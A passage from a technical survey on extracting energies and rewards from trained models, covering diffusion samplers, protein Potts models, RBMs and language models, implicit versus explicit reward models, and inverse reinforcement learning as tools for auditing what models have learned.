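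They tested the idea on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of which were ones. A diffusion model with a standard noise schedule reproduced the proportions of the two digits with a relative error of 1%. The researchers then changed the schedule so that the sampler spent little time at the informative noise levels, which cut the index to a tenth. The relative error rose to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, although the digits looked just as good.

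In another test they used the exact score of a known distribution, so there was no learning error. With only 100 sampling steps, schedules with a low index still distorted the shares. An inspector who measures a diffusion model's preferences by counting its outputs is therefore measuring the network and the sampler together. Developers often shorten the sampling schedule to save time, and Dennehy and colleagues warn that this can favour some clusters over others without causing visible flaws in the images.

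### Getting the energy levels right

The diffusion sampler can recover the shares because it passes through all the noise levels. An energy function for clean data has to give the shares directly, and training on slopes alone doesn't ensure that it does. OuYang and colleagues therefore added the classification loss described in the previous section, which trains the energies to identify a sample's noise level.

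The two-cluster example shows why this works. In a mix of equal numbers of clean and noisy points, a point at x = 5, the centre of the right cluster, is clean with probability 83% if that cluster holds 80% of the data, and 76% if it holds 20%. The probability depends on the cluster's share even though the clean scores at that point are practically identical in the two cases.

OuYang and colleagues compared training methods on artificial data with 40 clusters. With score matching alone, the classification loss rose from 9 in 8 dimensions to 384 in 128 dimensions, meaning the energies at different noise levels were badly inconsistent. With their method, the loss stayed between 4.0 and 4.4. Both methods produced samples of broadly similar quality, so the bad energies were hard to detect from the samples. In a test on a small molecule, adding the classification loss to an existing method raised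 the estimated free energy of dissolving the molecule from 27.3 to 29.0, closer to the reference value of 29.4. With two noise levels, the loss requires only one extra network evaluation per training sample. OuYang and colleagues have not yet tried it on large image models.

Dual score matching also links the noise levels. The network returns an energy for each combination of image and noise level, and developers train the energy's slope with respect to each. At the highest noise level the energy is known, because the data have become almost pure noise. Adding up the changes from there down to zero noise gives the log-probability of a clean image, including the contribution of Z. OuYang and colleagues point out that at low noise, the slope with respect to the noise level is nearly as insensitive to the shares as the ordinary score, so information about the shares again has to come from intermediate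 levels. When they tested a loss of this kind on the 40 clusters, the classification loss was between 6 and 21, better than with score matching alone, but the samples were clearly worse.

### Equilibrium Matching and the price of an explicit energy

Some image models drop the separate noise levels and learn a single landscape. In *Equilibrium Matching*, Wang and Du (2025) mix each training image with a random amount of noise and train a network to point from the image towards the noise, without giving it the noise level as an input. The training target shrinks to zero at clean images, so that real images become resting points. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise and moves against the network's output until it comes to rest. The largest model reached an FID of 1.90 on ImageNet, slightly better than the 2.06 of a comparable model that uses noise levels.

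The implicit version outputs only a field, which Wang and Du found to be approximately conservative, and has no energy to read. They also built an explicit version, which converts the network's output to a single number and trains on the gradient of that number. In a smaller model, this worsened the FID from 57.5 to between 73 and 76, or to 63.9 when training started from a trained implicit model. Wang and Du treat the explicit version mainly as a diagnostic tool.

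These results seem to conflict with those of Salimans and Ho, who found no such drawback. Wang and Du attribute the problem to training, which requires second derivatives and is numerically unstable. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) gives a reason that would apply even with perfect training. In an ordinary diffusion model, the correct answer at every noise level is a gradient, so requiring the network to output a gradient doesn't rule it out. Equilibrium Matching blends all the levels into one field, which need not be a gradient. When it isn't, the requirement rules out the best answer. The paper's remedy is to multiply the energy's gradient by a learned positive number at each point. The sampler still moves downhill on an explicit energy, but the length of each step no longer has to match the slope.

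Energy Matching, an earlier method, trains in two stages. According to Wang and Du, it first learns a flow from noise to data, then refines the result near the data using Langevin dynamics, which takes noisy downhill steps. They consider it hard to scale to large datasets, though they are comparing it with their own method.

An explicit energy from Equilibrium Matching is also not a log-probability. Wang and Du chose the size of the target slopes by hand and multiplied the slopes by 4 because this gave better images. In the explicit version, the same change would make every energy difference four times as large with the same data. An inspector can use such an energy to rank images, but can't convert a difference of 2 into odds.

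Researchers have so far learned little about real images even from the ranking. Wang and Du trained an explicit model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and checked whether unfamiliar images received higher energies than familiar ones. The success rate, for which 0.5 is chance, was 1.00 for images of a single constant colour, but only 0.55 for house numbers and 0.49 for textures. The house-number result is better than the 0.24 they list for Glow, a failure that Nalisnick and colleagues had found, but the energy still hardly distinguished house numbers from animals and vehicles.

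## Tests against physical measurements: protein sequence models

Biologists have measured part of what a good energy function for proteins should contain, whereas nobody has an independent list of this kind for photographs. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so biologists write the chain as text in a 20-letter alphabet. Related proteins from different species form a family, whose members fold into similar shapes but have different letters at many positions.

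If two positions touch in a folded protein, a mutation at one can weaken the attraction between them and a mutation at the other can restore it. Evolution therefore leaves correlations between the amino acids at those positions across the protein family's sequences. X-ray crystallography shows which positions touch without using these correlations, so researchers can fit a model to the sequences alone, infer contacts from it and count how many are real. The energy in such a model measures how typical a sequence is of those that survived evolution. That isn't a goal, but checking the inferred contacts against measured ones is an unusually rigorous test of methods for extracting what a model has learned.

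### Reading contacts from a Potts model

The standard energy-based model of a protein family is the Potts model, a Boltzmann machine whose units each take one of 20 values instead of two. Most versions add a 21st value for gaps, because relatives differ in length. The energy of a sequence A₁, …, A_L is

E = −Σᵢ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ eᵢⱼ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)

where hᵢ is the bias for each letter at position i, and eᵢⱼ is a table of couplings, one for each combination of letters at positions i and j. A protein of 100 letters has 4,950 pairs of positions with 400 combinations each, or about 2 million couplings.

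Fitting this energy separates direct from indirect correlations. If position 1 touches position 2 and position 2 touches position 3, the letters at 1 and 3 are correlated too, even if they are far apart. As a simplified example, suppose the letters are plain numbers, with a correlation of 0.5 for each touching pair and 0.25 for positions 1 and 3. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) introduced a fast approximation in which the couplings are minus the entries of the inverse correlation matrix. In this example, the couplings are 0.67 for the touching pairs and exactly 0 for positions 1 and 3.

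The analyst then reduces each table of 400 couplings to one number, the coupling norm. The analyst can shift part of any coupling into the biases without changing the energy of any sequence, so the first step is to centre the table to make every row and column average zero. The coupling norm is the square root of the sum of the centred table's squared entries.

Some positions have large norms with nearly every partner. To correct for this background, the analyst subtracts the norm that the two positions' averages would predict:

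corrected norm = norm − (average for i × average for j) / overall average

Suppose the overall average is 0.6. A pair with a norm of 0.9 whose positions average 0.8 and 0.7 gets a corrected norm of −0.03. A pair with a norm of 0.7 whose positions average 0.5 and 0.6 gets 0.2, so it ranks higher. The analyst then ranks all pairs by corrected norm, leaves out pairs that are neighbours on the chain, and predicts that the top pairs touch.

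### How many predicted contacts are real

Morcos and colleagues tested 131 protein families, each with more than 1,000 sufficiently different sequences. They ranked pairs by "direct information", the statistical dependence that a pair's coupling would produce alone, instead of by corrected norms. On average, 84% of the top 20 pairs were within 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of each other. In a bacterial protein that helps to switch on genes, 19 of the top 20 pairs were contacts, compared with 13 when ranked by plain correlation. If at least 70% of predictions had to be right, an analyst could typically accept 52 pairs per structure with direct information but only 5 with plain correlation.

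In *Origins of coevolution between residues distant in protein 3D structures*, Anishchenko, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2017) applied a later program, GREMLIN, to 3,883 proteins. They used a stricter distance limit of 5 Å for contacts and a longer list of predictions, with one pair for every two positions in the protein. About 75% of these pairs were contacts.

Many of the apparent errors were real contacts too. Most pairs between 5 and 15 Å apart touched in at least one related protein. About a third of the pairs more than 15 Å apart touched between identical copies of the protein that join into a larger complex. Morcos and colleagues describe a protein that forms a ring of seven copies. Three of its top 20 pairs are far apart within a single copy but within 5 Å of each other between neighbouring copies.

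Other large couplings had different causes. Morcos and colleagues found two positions more than 14 Å apart that both touch the same manganese ion. In proteins with repeated segments, GREMLIN's accuracy fell to 62%. An inspector can therefore infer from a large coupling that two positions constrain each other, but needs other evidence to explain why. Protein researchers could consult thousands of measured structures, but nobody has comparable measurements of a chatbot's preferences.

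A ranked list of pairs also omits some information about function. In the trypsin family, another method had found three groups of positions, each linked to a different function. Morcos and colleagues correctly predicted 25 contacts in this family, but only 8 were within those groups.

### What hidden units revealed

Restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) can represent larger patterns. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson trained them on 20 protein families in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data* (2019). Each hidden unit has a weight for every letter at every position, so a reader can see which letters activate it. Some of the clearest results came from the Kunitz domain, a protein building block of about 55 positions that blocks protein-cutting enzymes such as trypsin.

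| Hidden unit | Pattern in the weights | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposite charges at positions 45 and 49 | A contact within a helix |
| 2 | Two cysteines, at positions 11 and 35 | A chemical bridge found in most members |
| 4 | A positively charged letter at position 12 | Probably the ability to block trypsin |
| 5 | A pattern spread over many positions | Bikunin, a group of closely related proteins |

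Earlier laboratory work supports the reading of unit 4 by showing that replacing the positively charged letter at position 12 destroyed one Kunitz domain's ability to block its target. Unit 5 reflects shared ancestry. Its weights alone don't reveal this, but Tubiana and colleagues found that the sequences with the strongest response were unusually similar overall.

These are selected examples from a machine with 100 hidden units. Tubiana and colleagues chose them partly for their sparse weights (mostly near zero) and partly by comparing them with the literature, though they also show the other units. In Hsp70, a much longer protein, they found a unit with a strong pattern that they could not trace in the literature. It resembles a unit that tracks binding preferences in another family, so they suggest that it affects binding too. This finding is closer to an audit because nobody knew the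 answer in advance, and it produced a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

The units are also clear largely because Tubiana and colleagues added a penalty during training to make the weights sparse. They report that stronger penalties made contact predictions worse. Their RBM was thus easier to read partly because they gave up some accuracy, a choice separate from using an energy.

Because the hidden units can express interactions among three or more positions, the RBM has no fixed table of pair couplings. To predict contacts, Tubiana and colleagues compared double mutations with single ones. If a and b are the original letters at two positions, and a′ and b′ are replacements, the interaction is

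log P(a′b′) − log P(a′b) − log P(ab′) + log P(ab)

with all other letters fixed. Suppose the original pair has opposite charges. Reversing either charge lowers the log-probability by 3, but reversing both lowers it by only 0.5. Two independent mutations would have lowered it by 6, so the interaction is 5.5. Z cancels, and the resulting contact predictions were about as accurate as those of a leading Potts method. An inspector can apply the same formula to any model that scores whole sequences, including an autoregressive transformer.

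### Designing proteins from a fitted energy

Tubiana and colleagues also generated new sequences by fixing chosen hidden units and sampling the rest. Some of their Kunitz sequences have the Bikunin pattern but lack the bridge between positions 11 and 35, a combination that never occurs in natural sequences. The RBM assigns these sequences probabilities comparable to those of natural ones, but only laboratory experiments can show whether they fold and work.

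In 2020, William Russ and colleagues used a model fitted to evolutionary data to design new versions of chorismate mutase, an enzyme that helps bacteria make amino acids, and tested them in the laboratory. UChicago News covered the work in *Machine learning reveals recipe for building artificial proteins*. Sampling from Potts models has produced new functional proteins, according to *Improving sequence-based modeling of protein families using secondary-structure quality assessment*.

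Sampled sequences that produce working proteins are good evidence that low energy is associated with biological function, but weaker evidence that people can interpret the energy, because sampling doesn't require interpreting any of the couplings.

### Reading contacts from transformers

Protein language models are transformers trained on sequences from many protein families at once. Most, including the widely studied ESM-2, are masked models, which learn to predict hidden letters in a sequence from the letters on both sides. Others, such as ProGen2, are autoregressive, like chatbots. A masked model doesn't directly give the probability of a complete sequence, so the equivalence that Blondel and colleagues proved doesn't apply to it.

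Masked models are still a useful comparison, because researchers often fit Potts models in nearly the same way, by predicting each letter from all the others. This method, called pseudolikelihood, avoids computing Z. A Potts model and ESM-2 can therefore have very similar training objectives and differ mainly in the function they fit.

Researchers can read contacts from a transformer's attention heads, the components that calculate how strongly each position draws on every other position. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) cites earlier work by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 6 of a model's 480 heads carried most of the information about contacts. Thorstenson uses ten proteins with known structures to choose the most informative heads, then averages those heads' attention maps for each new protein, which takes one pass through the network.

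The categorical Jacobian extracts contacts from a protein language model without using known structures. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) replace each letter of a protein with every other letter in turn and record how the model's scores change at all positions. This gives a table of letter combinations for every pair of positions, like the Potts couplings, and the same norms and background correction turn these tables into a list of contacts.

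Applied to a Potts model, this procedure returns the couplings. The model's score for letter b at position j is hⱼ(b) plus the couplings between b and all the other letters. Changing position i from a to a′ therefore changes the score by

eᵢⱼ(a′, b) − eᵢⱼ(a, b)

whatever the rest of the sequence contains. In ESM-2, the change can depend on every other letter, so an inspector gets a different table for each protein. Zhang and colleagues also found that small numerical changes to ESM-2's input barely affected its output, although in a Potts model a change of any size reveals the same coupling. They had to replace whole letters.

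The researchers compared three read-outs on 1,431 proteins, counting only contacts between positions more than 24 apart on the chain. The linear model is a fast approximation to the Potts model. The contact head is a small predictor that other researchers had trained on ESM-2's attention maps using known structures.

| Read-out | Work for a new protein of 300 letters | Known structures needed | Average precision |
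|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of the family | Collect and align relatives, then fit | No | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | About 5,700 passes | No | 0.80 |
| Contact head of ESM-2 | One pass | Yes | 0.87 |

The less readable model gave the more accurate read-out. But ESM-2 was trained on many families, and its training data may have included these proteins or close relatives. Thorstenson tested a smaller ESM-2 on 29 more recent proteins after filtering out those with close matches in a sequence database. The Jacobian's precision was 0.37, compared with 0.73 on a sample from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Averaging ten attention heads gave a higher precision on the new proteins, 0.46, but this was also a drop of at least 30 points. Thorstenson treats these drops as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, since the new proteins may also be harder.

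Both methods failed on autoregressive models. On the larger of two ProGen2 models, the averaged attention heads reached a precision of 0.11, and a version of the Jacobian based on internal activity reached 0.06. Thorstenson suggests that contact information in attention may depend on training with context from both sides, but doesn't claim to have shown this because so few models were tested.

ProGen2 may still have the information. The double-mutation formula compares complete sequences, which the earlier two-token example showed is the safer way to read an autoregressive model. Zhang and colleagues point out that others have used this approach on simpler models, but that it takes too much computation for large protein language models. A protein of 300 letters has about 16 million double mutations.

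### Correct contacts from a different computation

A transformer may predict contacts accurately without finding them the way a Potts model does. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by renaming the amino acids consistently, for example by changing every A to K and every K to R. Renaming preserves the correlations between positions, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences predicts the same contacts. When they renamed all 20 letters at random, a mid-sized ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts. It kept about 66% when they exchanged letters only among chemically similar amino acids.

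The comparison is slightly uneven because Batra and Keluskar refitted the Potts model but did not retrain ESM-2. A transformer trained from scratch on renamed sequences would presumably do as well as before, since its architecture treats all letters the same. They partly address this by testing MSA Transformer, which takes a family of aligned sequences as input and could in principle infer the correlations from them. It kept only 15% of its contacts after the renaming. Their results show that these models rely on what they learned about particular amino acids, so an inspector can't treat them as equivalent to Potts models.

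Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 has stored statistics about pairs of sequence motifs and looks up contacts when it recognises the motifs. They hid most of a protein's sequence, leaving two short segments that touch, and gradually revealed more letters. Revealing letters next to the segments restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as revealing letters at random. In one protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbouring letters revealed on each side and complete with 14.

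Protein structure predictors can make confident mistakes. A shortened version of human myoglobin lacks two of the helices that normally cover its water-repelling interior, so it probably doesn't fold properly. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's internal activity, still gave it nearly the same shape as that part of the full protein. AlphaFold2, which uses aligned sequences of related proteins, made the same mistake.

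### Sparse autoencoders on protein models

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find interpretable features inside these transformers. *InterPLM* (2024) identified up to 2,548 such features per layer of ESM-2 and matched them to as many as 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. On a much larger scale, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 features for the 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC, a successor to ESM-2. GPT-5 agents labelled every feature, 2,984 of them as ligand-binding sites and 1,189 as catalytic functions.

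*LAMBDA* tested a feature of Evo 2, a DNA language model, that the model's developers had associated with prophages, viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The feature responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. As a detector it scored 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used the model directly.

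As with a probe, finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues therefore intervened on internal activity to test which features contact prediction depends on (*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*). The mechanism in their title, in which short motifs trigger recognition of larger protein domains, fits well with the abrupt recovery of contacts that Zhang and colleagues saw.

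SAEs can suggest biology that nobody was looking for, like the unexplained hidden unit in Hsp70. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found features that help predict protein properties but have no known function, and they propose that some reflect undiscovered mechanisms. Sparsity helps make both approaches readable. MIT News quotes the researcher Onkar Gujral as saying that forcing a representation to be very sparse "ends up resulting in interpretability", and Tubiana and colleagues used sparsity for the same purpose in an energy-based model.

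### Whether the advantage survives in deep energies

Contacts are easy to read from a Potts model for the same reason as the rules of Sudoku. Both concern pairs, and the inspector knows in advance to look for pairs. Giving larger interactions their own entries quickly becomes impractical, since a table of all three-way interactions for a protein of 100 amino acids would have about 1.3 billion entries.

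Zhang and colleagues estimate that storing just the pair couplings for 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters, whereas ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion. ESM-2 can use far fewer parameters if families share motifs, but then no single parameter belongs to one pair of positions in one family. A deep energy network trained on all the families would also benefit from sharing parameters, and its weights would probably be just as hard to interpret.

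The RBM already shows part of this change. Although it has only one hidden layer and a sparsity penalty, Tubiana and colleagues had to compute its pair interactions from the scores of mutated sequences. Someone inspecting a deep energy network could do the same, and would have an advantage over users of ESM-2 because one evaluation scores the whole protein. An autoregressive transformer has the same advantage. None of these studies tests a deep energy network on contacts. A fair comparison would train a deep energy network and an autoregressive transformer of similar size on the same protein families, then apply the double-mutation formula to both.

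## Experiments that recover a reward from a trained model's behaviour

Researchers cannot measure a model's goals directly, but they can choose a goal, train a model to pursue it, and check whether a reward computed from the trained model matches that goal. Several groups have tried this with diffusion models that control simulated robots and with fine-tuned language models. In some of the experiments, they checked only whether the recovered reward helped to train another model, which is a weaker test because many wrong rewards lead to the right behaviour.

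### Subtracting one diffusion model from another

A diffusion model can plan for a robot by removing noise from a whole trajectory (a list of future states and actions), much as an image model removes noise from a picture. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) compared pairs of such planners, each with a base model trained on aimless or clumsy behaviour and an expert model trained on behaviour that earned a high reward. They looked for a reward that would turn the base model into the expert.

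They relied on classifier guidance, a common way of steering a diffusion model. At every denoising step, the sampler adds the gradient of some function ρ to the model's score, which pulls samples towards high values of ρ. Nuti and colleagues prove that only one correction makes the base model reproduce the expert's entire denoising process:

∇ρ(x) = s_expert(x) − s_base(x)

where s is each model's score. If both scores are exact, they are gradients of log-probabilities, so ρ(x) equals log(p_expert(x) / p_base(x)) plus a constant. A fine-tuned language model's implicit reward is also a log-ratio of this kind, multiplied by β.

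The output of a real diffusion network is rarely the exact gradient of a function, so the difference between two networks' outputs may not be one either. Nuti and colleagues therefore train a third network, which returns a single number, so that its gradient matches the difference as closely as possible. The method needs no simulator and no new attempts at the task.

A log-ratio measures what the expert does more often than the base model, which isn't quite the same as what the expert aims for. Suppose the base robot's positions along a corridor follow a normal distribution centred at 0 metres with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert's are centred at 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-ratio peaks at 2.67 metres because the base robot rarely gets that far. If the base robot spread itself evenly along the corridor, the peak would be at 2 metres, the expert's most common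 position.

The main test used mazes in which a ball has to roll to a goal. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on journeys between random points and eight expert models, each on journeys to a single fixed goal. Five repetitions gave 160 recovered rewards, and in 125 of them (78%) the highest reward was within one grid cell of the true goal. The share was about the same for simple and complicated mazes, and still 75% in a smaller test with a thousandth of the data.

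The researchers also trained new agents from scratch on the recovered rewards. On average, these agents earned 74% as much of the true reward as agents trained on the true reward, ranging from 82% in the open maze to 65% in one of the harder mazes. This is some of the best evidence that a reward can be recovered from diffusion models, because the researchers knew the true reward and the method did not use it.

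The evidence from walking and running robots is less direct. Nuti and colleagues recovered a reward from base models trained on low-scoring data and expert models trained on high-scoring data, then tested whether it could steer the base models to better scores. They did not compare it with the true reward, which mainly measures forward speed. Steering raised the average score over three robots from 27.8 to 32.4, with about three-quarters of the gain coming from one robot, Walker2D. A classifier with the same architecture, trained to tell expert trajectories from base ones, left the average at 27.8. The recovered reward also helped a stronger model that had not been used to fit it, raising its average from 71.4 to 78.8, compared with 75.7 with the classifier.

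Finally, they applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion and a modified version, Safe Stable Diffusion, which avoids violent and hateful pictures. The recovered reward distinguished the two systems' outputs with over 90% accuracy. The highest-scoring images were harmless, while the lowest-scoring ones were typically disturbing. But the two systems have identical weights and differ only in the sampling loop, which in the safe version steers images away from a set of undesirable prompts. The method therefore recovered a rule people had added to the sampler rather than a preference learned by a network. An auditor might still want to know about such a rule, since it affects what users see.

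### From a robot's score to its energy

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, need only one model. Their system, EnergyFlow, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, learns an energy for each action a in each state s from an expert's demonstrations. They assume that the expert follows the Boltzmann formula

π(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

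where α is a temperature and Q*, the soft Q-value, is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of everything that can follow. It plays the same part as the logit in the equations that link energy-based and autoregressive language models.

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action removes Z(s), which depends only on the state:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q*(s, a) / α

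The left-hand side is the score that a diffusion policy learns. EnergyFlow's network returns an energy E, and training matches the negative gradient of E to the score. Integrating over actions then gives

E(a, s) = −Q*(s, a)/α + c(s)

with an unknown offset c(s) for each state. Within a state, the offset cancels, so the action with the lowest energy is the one the expert values most. Between states, the energies aren't comparable, because demonstrations show which action the expert prefers in a situation but not how good the situation is.

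An inspector can't tell whether closing the gripper is itself the robot's goal or just a step towards lifting the object.

Ji and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the learned score. If the score is never wrong by more than η, the energy difference between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. They call the assumption of a maximum error mild because networks with bounded weights change smoothly. But smoothness limits only how fast the error can grow, so the error can still be large, and learned scores are least reliable where there is little data. The bound is most useful for comparing actions close to those in the demonstrations.

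Making the energy explicit did not hurt performance. On five manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, EnergyFlow succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.2% for Diffusion Policy, a standard method that outputs only a vector. The gap was largest on the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, where the rates were 84.2% and 77.2%. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because Ji and colleagues gave Diffusion Policy the same network apart from the output layer. EnergyFlow also did better when they moved objects further from their usual starting positions. Robot actions have far fewer dimensions than images, which may be why the training difficulties of explicit Equilibrium Matching didn't appear here.

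### When typical actions make a poor reward

Ji and colleagues then used the energy as a reward to train new agents on two of the tasks. With the raw energy, the agents soon stopped improving. They explain that maximising likelihood under the demonstrations can encourage an agent to stay in common states instead of moving towards the goal. The idling car in the driving log is an example of the same problem.

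The offset c(s) can also cause errors, because it acts as a bonus or penalty for being in a particular state. If it adds 2 per step in a resting position, an agent that rests for 100 steps earns an extra 200. The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't rule this out, because a bonus that depends only on the current state generally doesn't have the required form.

Centred shaping computes a reward by subtracting the energy of an action from the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. If the chosen action has energy 1 and the random ones average 4, the reward is 3. Adding 10 to every energy in that state does not change the reward. Agents trained with this reward succeeded almost as often as agents trained on an oracle reward, which uses the task's true measure of progress. Adding a simple bonus for completing the task worked best.

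Centring removes the arbitrary offset but doesn't reveal how good each state is. Suppose an action is a single number, and the expert's choices in one state vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the random actions have a standard deviation of 1, the best action has a centred reward of 50. In another state, where the expert's choices have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action has a centred reward of only 2. The agent therefore gets 25 times as much reward for acting correctly in the state where the expert was more precise. Under the Boltzmann assumption, that precision implies that mistakes matter more there, but not that the expert wanted to be in that state.

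The reward also depends on the noise level at which the program evaluates the energy. On one task, the agents' success rate was 95.3% at the best setting and 72.6% at the noisiest.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the energy was useful for training, but not whether it agreed with a known true reward. If an agent is rewarded for resembling the demonstrator more closely than a random agent does, it will tend to succeed whenever the demonstrator did, whatever the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The simulator supplies an oracle reward, so researchers could correlate the energy with it directly.

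### Two ways to get a reward from a language model

The most direct experiments on language models compare explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model has an added linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. The negative of that number is an energy, since it is not normalised. An implicit reward model calculates the reward from the token probabilities of a fine-tuned model and its reference model. Developers can train both kinds from the same network, on the same human comparisons and with the same loss, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of whether a transformer benefits from outputting an energy.

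In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit rewards using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response first, where guessing would score 50%. On new comparisons from the training dataset, neither was clearly better, with the explicit reward more accurate 52% of the time. On five other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst.

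For example, after training the smallest model on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, the explicit and implicit rewards both scored 70.8% on new data of the same kind. On the other datasets, the explicit reward scored 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. But when the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, the implicit reward did slightly better on two of the five other datasets and had the higher average on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

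These accuracies measure how often a reward agrees with the judgements of people or GPT-4, not how faithfully it describes a model. The implicit reward correctly describes how fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities, even where the change was a mistake. An explicit reward model is a separate network. Its scores don't describe a chatbot's behaviour unless developers train the chatbot on them, and even then the chatbot may learn something else. The implicit reward may therefore have low accuracy because it correctly describes a model that learned the wrong preferences.

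### Why rephrasing changes the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each reward changes during training. When an explicit reward model's internal representations are held fixed, training on one comparison raises the score of every response whose representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. These representations capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response tends to score higher too. The change in an implicit reward also depends on which exact tokens the responses share, so a paraphrase that uses different tokens can score lower after training.

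For example, suppose a model answers a question with one word, which is "Yes" or "Sure" 40% of the time each, and "No" or "Nope" 10% of the time each. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "No" by 1. The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" do not change. After normalisation, "Sure" and "Nope" are both 0.62 times as probable as before, so with β = 1 both have an implicit reward of −0.48. The model has not learned which of them is better. An explicit reward model would probably give "Sure" and "Yes" similar scores.

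Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed internal representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. With longer responses, accuracy can be worse than guessing. They trained four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with agreement always the preferred response. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Testing whether such a model favours agreement could therefore give opposite results for different phrasings.

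They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
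| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row goes against the general pattern, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work. It also seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards usually did better on unfamiliar data. The datasets may explain this, because most of those Lin and colleagues used contained chat or summaries, where the topics overlap and much of the change is in wording.

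Razin and colleagues show that a language model can have an accurate implicit reward without being able to generate good answers. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, although the same language model could not produce a single correct one. This contradicts an earlier explanation for the gap, which was that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also generate good answers.

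That result implies that an inspector who infers preferences from sampled outputs can miss some of them. If fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, the answer's implicit reward rises by 2.3β, but the model will still almost never write it. The inspector can detect the preference only by scoring that answer.

Together, the two studies show that the form of the output can affect what a network learns, even when both forms can express the same preferences. The energy-like output generalised better in most of these tests, but it did not make the reward easier to explain, because the score still comes from the internal representations of a transformer with billions of weights.

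### Working backwards from a language model's outputs

An outsider who can't see a model's probabilities can still collect its outputs and apply inverse reinforcement learning to them. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models with a known reward, a classifier that penalises toxic text, and then tried to recover that reward.

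The method, maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, treats the fine-tuned model's non-toxic outputs as expert examples and the original model's toxic outputs as inferior attempts. A linear layer over the original model's internal representations learns to score the expert examples higher, with a double penalty whenever a toxic output scores higher instead. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

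When fine-tuning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward did no better than chance. This suggests that the method picks up something about the fine-tuned model. The researchers also used the recovered rewards to fine-tune fresh copies of both models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% reached with the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards had little effect, lowering the probability from 23.7% to about 22%.

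Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the original classifier did. That is useful for filtering toxic text, but it is evidence against the recovered rewards being faithful copies, which would have reproduced the classifier's mistakes. In a simpler experiment with sentences such as "The [person] is [adjective]", they compared the recovered reward directly with the reward used in training and found a rank correlation of 0.40. The training reward took only a few distinct values, so even a good copy would have had trouble reaching a correlation of 1.

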